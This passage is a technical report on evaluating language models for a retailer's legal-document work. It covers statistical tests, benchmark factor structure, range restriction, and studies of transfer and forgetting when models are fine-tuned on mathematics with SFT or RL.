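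The retailer should therefore compare the 16-bit and quantised models separately for each letter type, language and length. Both models read the same letters, so the paired formula applies. If exactly one of them is right on 6% of letters, measuring the difference in accuracy to within 2 points takes about 580 letters in each group. With 130 letters, the margin is about 4 points either way.

The retailer doesn't need to label every letter, because letters on which the two models give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy. It can run both models on 580 unlabelled letters and ask a lawyer to judge only the 35 or so on which their answers differ. This gives the change in accuracy, but not the accuracy of either model. If the models use any randomness, the retailer should first run the 16-bit model twice and count how often its answers differ between runs.

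### Comparing free-text answers

Summaries and draft replies vary in wording from run to run, so exact agreement is too strict a test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a method that works whether the prompt or the model has changed.

1. Generate k answers under the original conditions and k under the new ones, for example with the quantised model.
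2. Turn each answer into an embedding and calculate the cosine similarity for every pair of original answers, and for every pair of one original and one new answer.
3. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k and repeat the calculation. Do this B times.
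5. If m of the random divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B).

The random divisions reuse the same answers, so the method needs no more runs of the model. With B = 999 divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A retailer that tests 130 letters separately at the 5% level should expect six or seven false alarms if nothing has changed, so it needs a stricter threshold for each letter.

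The method takes little work because it needs no correct answers, but it detects only a change in meaning, not whether the change is an improvement or a loss. It also depends on the embedding. Two summaries that differ only in giving the deadline as the 4th or the 14th may have almost identical embeddings, and in a legal letter that difference matters most. The retailer should extract dates, sums and names from the summaries and compare them directly.

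## Judging what a score in one domain says about others

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If this pattern were strong enough, the retailer could avoid a lot of testing by inferring how well a model would summarise contracts from its score on a public science exam, or from the retailer's own results for it on legal letters.

In large comparisons of models of all sizes and ages, the average correlation between two tests is about 0.6 to 0.8. Much of that correlation comes from comparing small, old models with large, new ones. Among models of similar size it is probably closer to 0.5, which is enough to shortlist models but not to choose between them.

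### Principal components and factors

Researchers summarise such correlations with two related methods. Both start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst first rescales each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the result.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue. Each of the K columns has a variance of 1, so the first component's share of the total is its eigenvalue divided by K. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

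(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, it comes to 75%.

Factor analysis instead assumes that something unobserved lies behind the scores. With one general factor, a model's rescaled score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = aⱼg + eⱼ

where g is the model's level on the general factor, the loading aⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including luck. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.85 have a correlation of 0.72. A principal component mixes shared and peculiar variance, while a factor covers only what the benchmarks share.

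Finding that one factor explains 75% of the variance is therefore little more than finding that the average correlation is about 0.75. The 75% figure is also less useful to a buyer than it sounds, because at that correlation a score on one benchmark accounts for only 56% (0.75²) of the variance in another.

Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the random tables. Factor analysis doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. If every developer improved mathematics, coding and general knowledge with each release, a strong general factor would appear even if the three abilities were unrelated.

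### The case for a general ability

Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the mean correlation between those tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Zhu found a mean correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks in a later snapshot of the same company's leaderboard, so the two 2026 papers' results are not independent.

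Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so they needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. Their model predicts a score as

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On their scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 33% and 88%. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

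A single capability number per model fits the data fairly well. The average R², the share of variance explained, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But the capability numbers were estimated partly from the same scores they were used to predict, so these figures overstate how well they would predict scores on a new benchmark.

Better evidence comes from an outside measure, the length of task a model can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the capability scale and task length on about 60% of the models that had such a measurement, then checked it on the rest. The scale predicted the logarithm of task length with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A buyer who wants a rough idea of a model's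 general ability is therefore better off starting with an index built from many tests than with any single score.

### The case against a single number

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models and found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of Python programming, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Krakauer takes this as a sign that coding ability is nearly independent of hard general knowledge. The evidence is thin, however, because only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison. If the correlation was calculated from about that many models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also recent, so most models tested on it are too, and many probably scored close to the maximum on HumanEval.

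Haznitrama and colleagues report a similar result for puzzles in which the model must complete a pattern of images. Scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. They tested ten models at most, so the true correlation could again be moderate. However, the format of a task clearly affects scores. In their test of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only images and 0.989 when the same information also appeared as text.

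Other studies find several factors instead of one. Zhu cites an analysis of 29 models that found three and another of 60 models that found eight. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and kept five factors using parallel analysis. The count depends partly on the rule for keeping factors and partly on sample size, because larger samples can reveal weaker factors. Kearns's five factors therefore don't contradict Zhu's one, which came from data with complete scores for only 96 model configurations.

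Krakauer also removed the first principal component from five benchmarks, after which seven of the ten correlations became negative and the mean was −0.24. Most of this effect is arithmetic, because when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores sum to about zero. The average correlation must then be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like, so the negative mean is weak evidence for Krakauer's view that abilities trade off against each other. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and HumanEval.

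For a buyer, the most useful result comes from *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and separated a general factor from a specific factor for each of six benchmarks. When the models were ranked by the general factor alone, about 90% of those in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the 40 or so in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The overall score could identify strong models, but small differences at the top depended on things other than general ability.

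### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. In Kearns's example, users care whether a model can do the mathematics in their taxes or insurance, not how it does on a particular set of problems. A mathematics score is useful to them only to the extent that it reflects that wider ability.

Benchmark developers often don't check this. In a review of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites, 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. A basic check is whether two tests of the same ability agree more closely than two tests of different abilities. In Kearns's data, two tasks that involve recalling details from lists had a correlation of 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying had a correlation of 0.11. All 19 tasks are supposed to test difficult reasoning, but a single score for them combines some very different abilities.

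Hardy and colleagues ran a stricter check by assigning questions to benchmarks at random. Their more flexible statistical models still fitted well, which suggests that a question's benchmark is an incomplete guide to which other questions it resembles. They also found that BIG-Bench Hard's specific factor had no reliable relationship with model size or any type of further training they recorded, so a gain on that benchmark mostly reflects general ability. IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, does have a strong specific factor that responds to training. A high IFEval score is therefore good evidence that a model follows instructions, but weaker evidence of its other abilities.

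### Why two tests disagree about economic benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. Zhu asked whether four of them measure anything that eight other benchmarks don't, and fixed the hypotheses in advance. The four were GDPval, in which judges compare the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks at the command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which a model uses software tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight covered science, coding, general knowledge, long documents and instruction following.

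Zhu first removed the trend over release dates from every benchmark and tested whether the four economic ones formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12. When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, the economic benchmarks loaded on the same one. But a general-knowledge test had a higher loading on that factor than either τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking, so "economic" would be a poor name for it.

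In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Zhu compared a baseline that used only the average of the 11 with predictions from three factors calculated from them. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the models being predicted, so no information leaked from the answers. The table gives the results averaged over the four economic benchmarks, with the error in standard deviations.

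| Information used | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Using three factors instead of the average lowered mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). So although the structural test found one dimension, the predictive test showed that a single number omits some information useful for prediction.

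The main reason is that the tests have very different thresholds. To count as a second factor, a pattern needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, which means explaining more variance than one and a half benchmarks contribute, and the second eigenvalue was only 0.91. The predictive test could detect an improvement of less than 4% of one benchmark's variance. With only 96 configurations, a real but modest second dimension can easily fail the eigenvalue test and pass the predictive one.

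The tests also differ in what they show. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the predictive result is evidence that the whole collection has more than one dimension, not that economic benchmarks are special.

Even that conclusion is somewhat fragile. It holds for two linear prediction methods but reverses for two based on decision trees, although the trees were less accurate overall. The predictors also included benchmarks closely related to the hidden one. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example, the model's score on Terminal-Bench Hard was still available. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a sharper test. The 11% for the first factor is also odd, since a factor that captured general ability should have done nearly as well as the plain average.

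For someone choosing a model, the size of the improvement matters more than its statistical significance. Using three numbers instead of one reduced the typical error by about 9%. The average provides most of the predictive accuracy, but individual models can still score far from the prediction. Qwen3.6 27B, run without reasoning, had one of the eight largest prediction errors on GDPval, where it did better than its other scores implied. Both tests also use only benchmark scores, so neither can replace trials with users.

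### Why the correlation shrinks among mid-size models

The correlation between scores in two domains depends on which models are in the sample. Height predicts basketball ability quite well in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, the correlation between scores is weaker when a buyer considers only mid-size models. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

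Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of scores on the first benchmark among the models under consideration, divided by the standard deviation among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the smaller group is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The scatter around the line, 1 − r², is unchanged, but the part that the first benchmark explains is multiplied by u². With r = 0.73 and half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.365/0.775, or 0.47. The last column of the table gives the chance that the better of two models on the first benchmark is also better on the second, assuming normally distributed scores.

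| Spread compared with all models | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 53% | 76% |
| 75% | 0.63 | 39% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 22% | 66% |
| 25% | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |

The right value of u depends on the candidates, but one half is plausible. A leaderboard of models from 1 to 100 billion parameters covers two tenfold steps in size, and the mid-size class covers one. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises steadily with the logarithm of size, so size should cause roughly half as much spread within the mid-size class as across the leaderboard. Mid-size models of very different ages may vary more than this, while a shortlist of three recent models with similar scores will vary much less.

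Range restriction also lowers the R² of Zhu's predictions. Predictions from three factors had a typical error of 0.433 standard deviations across the whole sample. If mid-size models' scores are half as spread out and the error stays the same size, the error is 87% of their standard deviation, and the R² falls from 0.81 to about 0.25. For the plain average, it falls from 0.77 to about 0.10.

Scores in different domains correlate less strongly after adjusting for model size or date. When Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A buyer comparing models of equal size would see roughly the lower figure, although all 19 tasks come from one collection, and scores on tests from different sources may correlate less. Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, and the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.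 In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for that drop includes zero. Some general ability evidently remains after these adjustments, so a score in one domain still helps predict scores in others, but less than the unadjusted correlation suggests.

### Contamination, targeted training and saturation

Contamination can raise or lower the correlation between test scores. If a developer's training data contains semantic duplicates of questions from many public tests, its models will do well on all of them, and the scores will appear to support each other. The training data has no such duplicates of the retailer's contracts, so the agreement won't extend to them. If only one test leaked, its score may rise while the others don't, as happened in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries.

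Training aimed at a benchmark has a similar effect, even without a leak. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which includes problems about murder mysteries, object placement and team allocation. For comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by 1.05 units. A buyer who chose models by IFEval would therefore partly be selecting for a kind of training that may not have helped models with long reasoning problems, and may even have made them worse at these. These are associations across thousands of uploaded models, so other differences between the models could also explain them.

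Strengths also vary by developer. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Predictions from a general capability index would therefore have been wrong for both families on the tasks where they differ most.

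Saturation removes the score differences that a correlation depends on. Once most candidates score above 90%, the remaining gaps come largely from luck and faulty questions. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. In Zhu's data, most scores on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, were bunched near the minimum. If all the mid-size candidates score that low, their order on the test is almost useless for predicting which would be best at anything else.

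### When a narrow score is informative

A score is most likely to carry over when the new domain requires the same abilities. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this within mathematics in *Beyond Scores*. They labelled the questions in three benchmarks by the abilities required, using a list of 35 that included algebra and solving a problem in several steps, and estimated how strong each of 41 models was in each ability. They then used a model's estimates from one benchmark to predict which questions it would get right on another. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 77–86% of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from knowing which questions are hard. One of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, also reuses questions from MMLU, and another was drawn from MMLU. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer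 than ten questions.

For the retailer, a model's score on finding deadlines in letters is probably some evidence of how well it finds deadlines in contracts. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model summarises contracts, which also requires deciding what to leave out. The format should match too, since a result on typed text may not apply to scanned pages. The candidates' scores also need to differ by clearly more than their margins of error, and none of the developers should have had a special reason to train for the narrow test.

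The retailer can check how far to trust a narrow score by pretending that a public benchmark is the untested domain.

1. Collect scores for recent mid-size models from one tester that ran them all under the same conditions. Keep one entry per base model, because ten fine-tuned copies of Qwen are not ten independent models.
2. Choose a target benchmark that resembles the intended work, and remove its close relatives from the predictors.
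3. Fit the relationship between the narrow score and the target on some of the models, then predict the target for the rest. For a stricter check, predict only the newest models.
4. Make the same predictions from release date and size alone, and from the average of all the other benchmarks. If the narrow score does no better than date and size, it adds nothing the retailer couldn't have read on the model card.
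5. Compare the error with the spread among mid-size models, and count how many pairs of models the prediction puts in the right order.
6. Repeat this with several targets. A score that predicts only one of them is a guide to that kind of task, not to ability in general.

A correlation estimated from a small sample of models is imprecise. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The retailer can also run a quick check by testing four models with clearly different letter scores on a small set of its own contracts. If the order changes by more than the margins of error, the letter scores are a poor guide to performance on contracts, and every candidate needs a contract test. If the order stays the same, that is mildly encouraging, because the two orders would match by chance only once in 24 times.

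## Training on one domain and measuring the effect on others

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task usually changes how well it does other tasks. Transfer is a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another, and it can be positive or negative. Forgetting is negative transfer to something the model could already do. For example, the retailer might train its model on legal letters and find that it no longer keeps to word limits when it summarises contracts.

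Several studies have trained models on mathematics alone and measured the effect on other domains. RL usually preserved other abilities, while short runs of SFT often seemed to damage them. Much of that difference disappears when SFT runs for longer or uses better example answers. Some of the reported damage is probably a scoring error rather than forgetting, because the models seem to have answered in a format that the scoring program could not read. The choice between SFT and RL therefore doesn't reliably predict what a particular model will lose, so the retailer needs to run its own tests before and after training.

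### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared each of more than 20 open reasoning models with the model it was trained from. They used three groups of tests: mathematics; other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning; and what they call non-reasoning, which included following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

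Nine of the 15 models in the main comparison had gone through SFT, and all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests. Five of the six RL models got better. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got worse, and was the only RL model with more than 14 billion parameters. Its loss relative to its gain in mathematics was almost the same as that of LIMO-32B, an SFT model of the same size.

This comparison is seriously confounded because all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions. An instruction-tuned model's score on an instruction-following test has more room to fall and less room to rise than a base model's. Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which both methods started from the same model.

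### Qwen3-14B trained on mathematics

The researchers trained three models from Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For the two SFT models, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. One model learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. They trained the third model with RL, checking only its final answers against the correct ones.

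The RL method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

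SFT makes the example answers more probable on average, whoever wrote them, so it can pull the model towards wording and habits that it would rarely have produced itself. RL trains the model on answers it already writes, which is the usual explanation for why it causes less forgetting than SFT.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. AIME is an American competition exam, and ACPBench tests planning. CoQA consists of questions in a conversation about a passage, and MC-TACO contains questions about time, such as how long an event usually lasts. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains invented facts.

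| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| *Other reasoning* | | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
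| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | | |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score. Both SFT models scored worse on coding, instruction following and HaluEval. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the audit, although it comes from one training run per method on one base model.

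The two methods also used very different amounts of data. RL ran for 140 steps, with 512 questions per step and 16 sampled answers per question, or about 1.1 million answers in total. SFT made one and a half passes over at most 47,000 example answers.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with an index. For each test b in a group, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, then average over the group:

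ΔR = average of (R_model,b − R_base,b) / R_base,b

The Transferability Index for a group is its ΔR as a percentage of the ΔR for mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR_group / ΔR_mathematics

An index of 50 means that the average relative gain in the group was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means that performance in the group got worse while performance in mathematics improved.

The RL model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its gains on the non-reasoning tests are 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval, an average of 52%. The index is 100 times the second average divided by the first, which is 29.3 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

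That figure doesn't show a broad benefit, because CoQA supplies 88% of the summed gains. The base model scored only 10% on CoQA, so a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182%. On MC-TACO, where the base model scored 67.7%, the same rise would count as 27%. Without CoQA, the index is about 5. RL clearly did no harm on these tests, but there is little evidence that it helped much.

Low starting scores distort the other-reasoning index even more. All three trained models gained more than 50 points on ACPBench, from a starting score of 10.7%, and these gains outweigh everything else in the group.

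| | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative gain in mathematics | 157% | 18% | 176% |
| Other-reasoning index | 86 | 742 | 84 |
| Other-reasoning index without ACPBench | −1 | −25 | 15 |
| Non-reasoning index | −41 | −250 | 29 |
| Non-reasoning index without CoQA | −37 | −247 | 5 |

The index of 742 for SFT without long reasoning is the most misleading number here. It would usually mean the model gained over seven times as much in other reasoning as in mathematics, but the model got worse on two of the four tests. Without ACPBench, the index is about −25.

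The index is divided by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain magnifies it, whether it is positive or negative. On the non-reasoning tests, the SFT model without long reasoning lost 45% on average, less than the 65% lost by the one with long reasoning, but its index of −250 makes it look six times as bad. If the mathematics score did not change, the index would be undefined, and if it fell even slightly, a loss elsewhere would produce a positive index.

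The 86 and 84 in the table are calculated from the published scores, but Huan and colleagues print 68.6 and 79.6. The 68.6 matches the model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. On the recalculated figures, the SFT model with long reasoning is slightly ahead of the RL model, although RL scored higher on three of the four tests. A table of percentage-point changes for each test is longer than an index but has none of these problems.

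### Looking for forgetting inside the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's predictions. If p is the probability that one model gives to a possible next token and q is the probability from the other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

Σ p ln(p/q)

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for SFT without long reasoning and 0.019 for RL. For a choice between two tokens that the base model considers equally likely, the first figure corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to about 86:14, and the second to a shift to about 60:40.

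One example prompt was to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. For each token the trained model wrote, the researchers checked its rank among the base model's predictions. The ranking had changed for 14 tokens after RL and 158 after SFT. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in the solution to a hard problem but are of little use in an email.

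A third measure, the shift in internal activations, fits the theory less well. On non-reasoning prompts, the shift was 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after SFT with long reasoning, although the two models' average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The retailer can reasonably use such measures to decide which outputs to read first, but they don't replace testing the outputs.

### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

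Mathematics might be an unusual domain to train on. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a set of 92,000 RL examples in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular tasks. The logic tasks include Zebra puzzles, in which the model works out from clues who owns what. In the simulation tasks, the model predicts a program's output without running it. In the tabular tasks, it answers questions about tables.

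To measure transfer, the researchers took 3,000 examples from each domain and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on each set. They trained another copy on all 18,000 examples together, then repeated everything with the 32-billion-parameter version. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic, simulation and tabular tasks mostly improved only after training on examples from their own domain. The 32B results followed much the same pattern.

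Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The web is full of mathematics and code, so RL in any domain may help the model use abilities it already has. Zebra puzzles are rarer, so the model has more to learn. This is plausible, but Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and the experiment didn't vary it.

Training on other domains helped much more with easy mathematics and coding tests than with the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench. For the retailer, a general improvement in reasoning might therefore help a model spot obvious deadlines in letters but is less likely to help with the hard cases.

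The main chart of these results is a heatmap with one column per test, and its colours need care. The researchers rescaled each column as

(a − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where a is the accuracy after a given kind of training. Suppose three kinds of training score 70%, 71% and 72% on one test and 5%, 25% and 45% on another. Both columns become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a difference of 2 points looks the same as one of 40. The colours show which training data was best for each test, but not whether the choice made much difference.

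The way the researchers chose checkpoints also biases the results towards transfer. They tested each run on 13 tasks every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average score. If a run briefly did well on every domain and then forgot most of them, the chart would show its scores from before it forgot them.

### Specialist and mixed training at 32 billion parameters

The copy trained on all six domains matched or came close to the specialists in their own domains. Its training set combined the specialists' six sets of 3,000 examples, so adding 15,000 examples from other domains did little harm to performance in any one domain. Cheng and colleagues then trained GURU-32B on the full dataset and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) and SimpleRL, two models trained mainly on mathematics. All three started from Qwen2.5-32B.

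| Test | GURU-32B | ORZ-32B | SimpleRL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| MATH500 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.3 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Zebra Puzzle | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 46.1 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | 55.5 | 38.3 | 55.3 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 54.2 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

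GURU-32B, which was trained on a mix of domains, had the best average score, but Zebra Puzzle alone accounts for 39% of its lead. ORZ-32B led by nearly 13 points on AIME and was also better at science, while the three models were practically equal on FinQA. ORZ is the better choice for mathematics, though GURU would probably suit more varied work.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the three teams used different data and training settings. SimpleRL and ORZ both specialise in mathematics, yet their scores differ by 20 points on AIME and 17 on IFEval. Training on mathematics therefore doesn't inevitably lead to an IFEval score as poor as ORZ's.

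Training on examples that are too hard can also lower a model's scores in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics problems and on mostly hard ones. The hard set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy Python tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Scores on two tests with tables changed by about 3 points in opposite directions, which could easily be chance because each test had at most 200 questions. The HumanEval result is stronger evidence because accuracy collapsed partway through the run. An evaluator who checks only difficult tasks for forgetting could miss this kind of loss.

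### New skills or better use of old ones

If the base model can already solve a problem occasionally, RL may only make the right answer more frequent. Cheng and colleagues examined this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, it equals

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts.

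On AIME, the base 7B model caught up with GURU-7B at 64 attempts, so RL had mainly made correct answers more frequent there. At 32B the base model never caught up, and on Zebra puzzles both GURU models solved problems that their base models did not solve in the attempts allowed. These results also changed with the randomness of the sampling, so Cheng and colleagues treat them as suggestive only. Still, if several attempts by the original model usually include a good answer, the retailer may get most of the benefit of RL by choosing among them.

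### Longer training can reverse the losses

Results like those for Qwen3-14B are often summarised as "SFT memorises, RL generalises". In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the SFT runs behind this summary stopped too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, for eight epochs (passes through the data) of 80 steps each. The table gives averages over three runs.

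| Step | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average length of IFEval answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

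Scores dipped early and then recovered, and the recovery took longer outside mathematics. A team that stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the training damaged instruction following. By the fourth epoch, the IFEval score was back at its starting level. Its final gain of 4 points is small, so it is safer to say that instruction following recovered than that it improved. The gains in coding and science are much larger than the variation between runs.

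Answer length helps explain the dip. At step 20, the average IFEval answer was 28,300 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768. Many answers must have reached the limit before the model finished them. The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned when to stop.

Early stopping explains only part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Their SFT run lasted about 140 steps and lowered the model's IFEval score by 27 points. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the score fell by 2.5 points by step 160 of the long run, and by 10 points in a separate run planned to last only one epoch. Differences in scoring may explain the rest. Ren and colleagues deleted the model's thinking before checking whether its answer followed the instructions, and Huan and colleagues don't mention doing this when they describe their scoring.

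When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics. Answers also began to get longer again. A late rise in answer length is therefore an easily measured warning sign that training has gone on too long.

### The example answers and the base model

The content of the examples mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same mathematics problems with different solutions. The fourth came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 4 × 6 + 25 = 49).

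| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, short solutions by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

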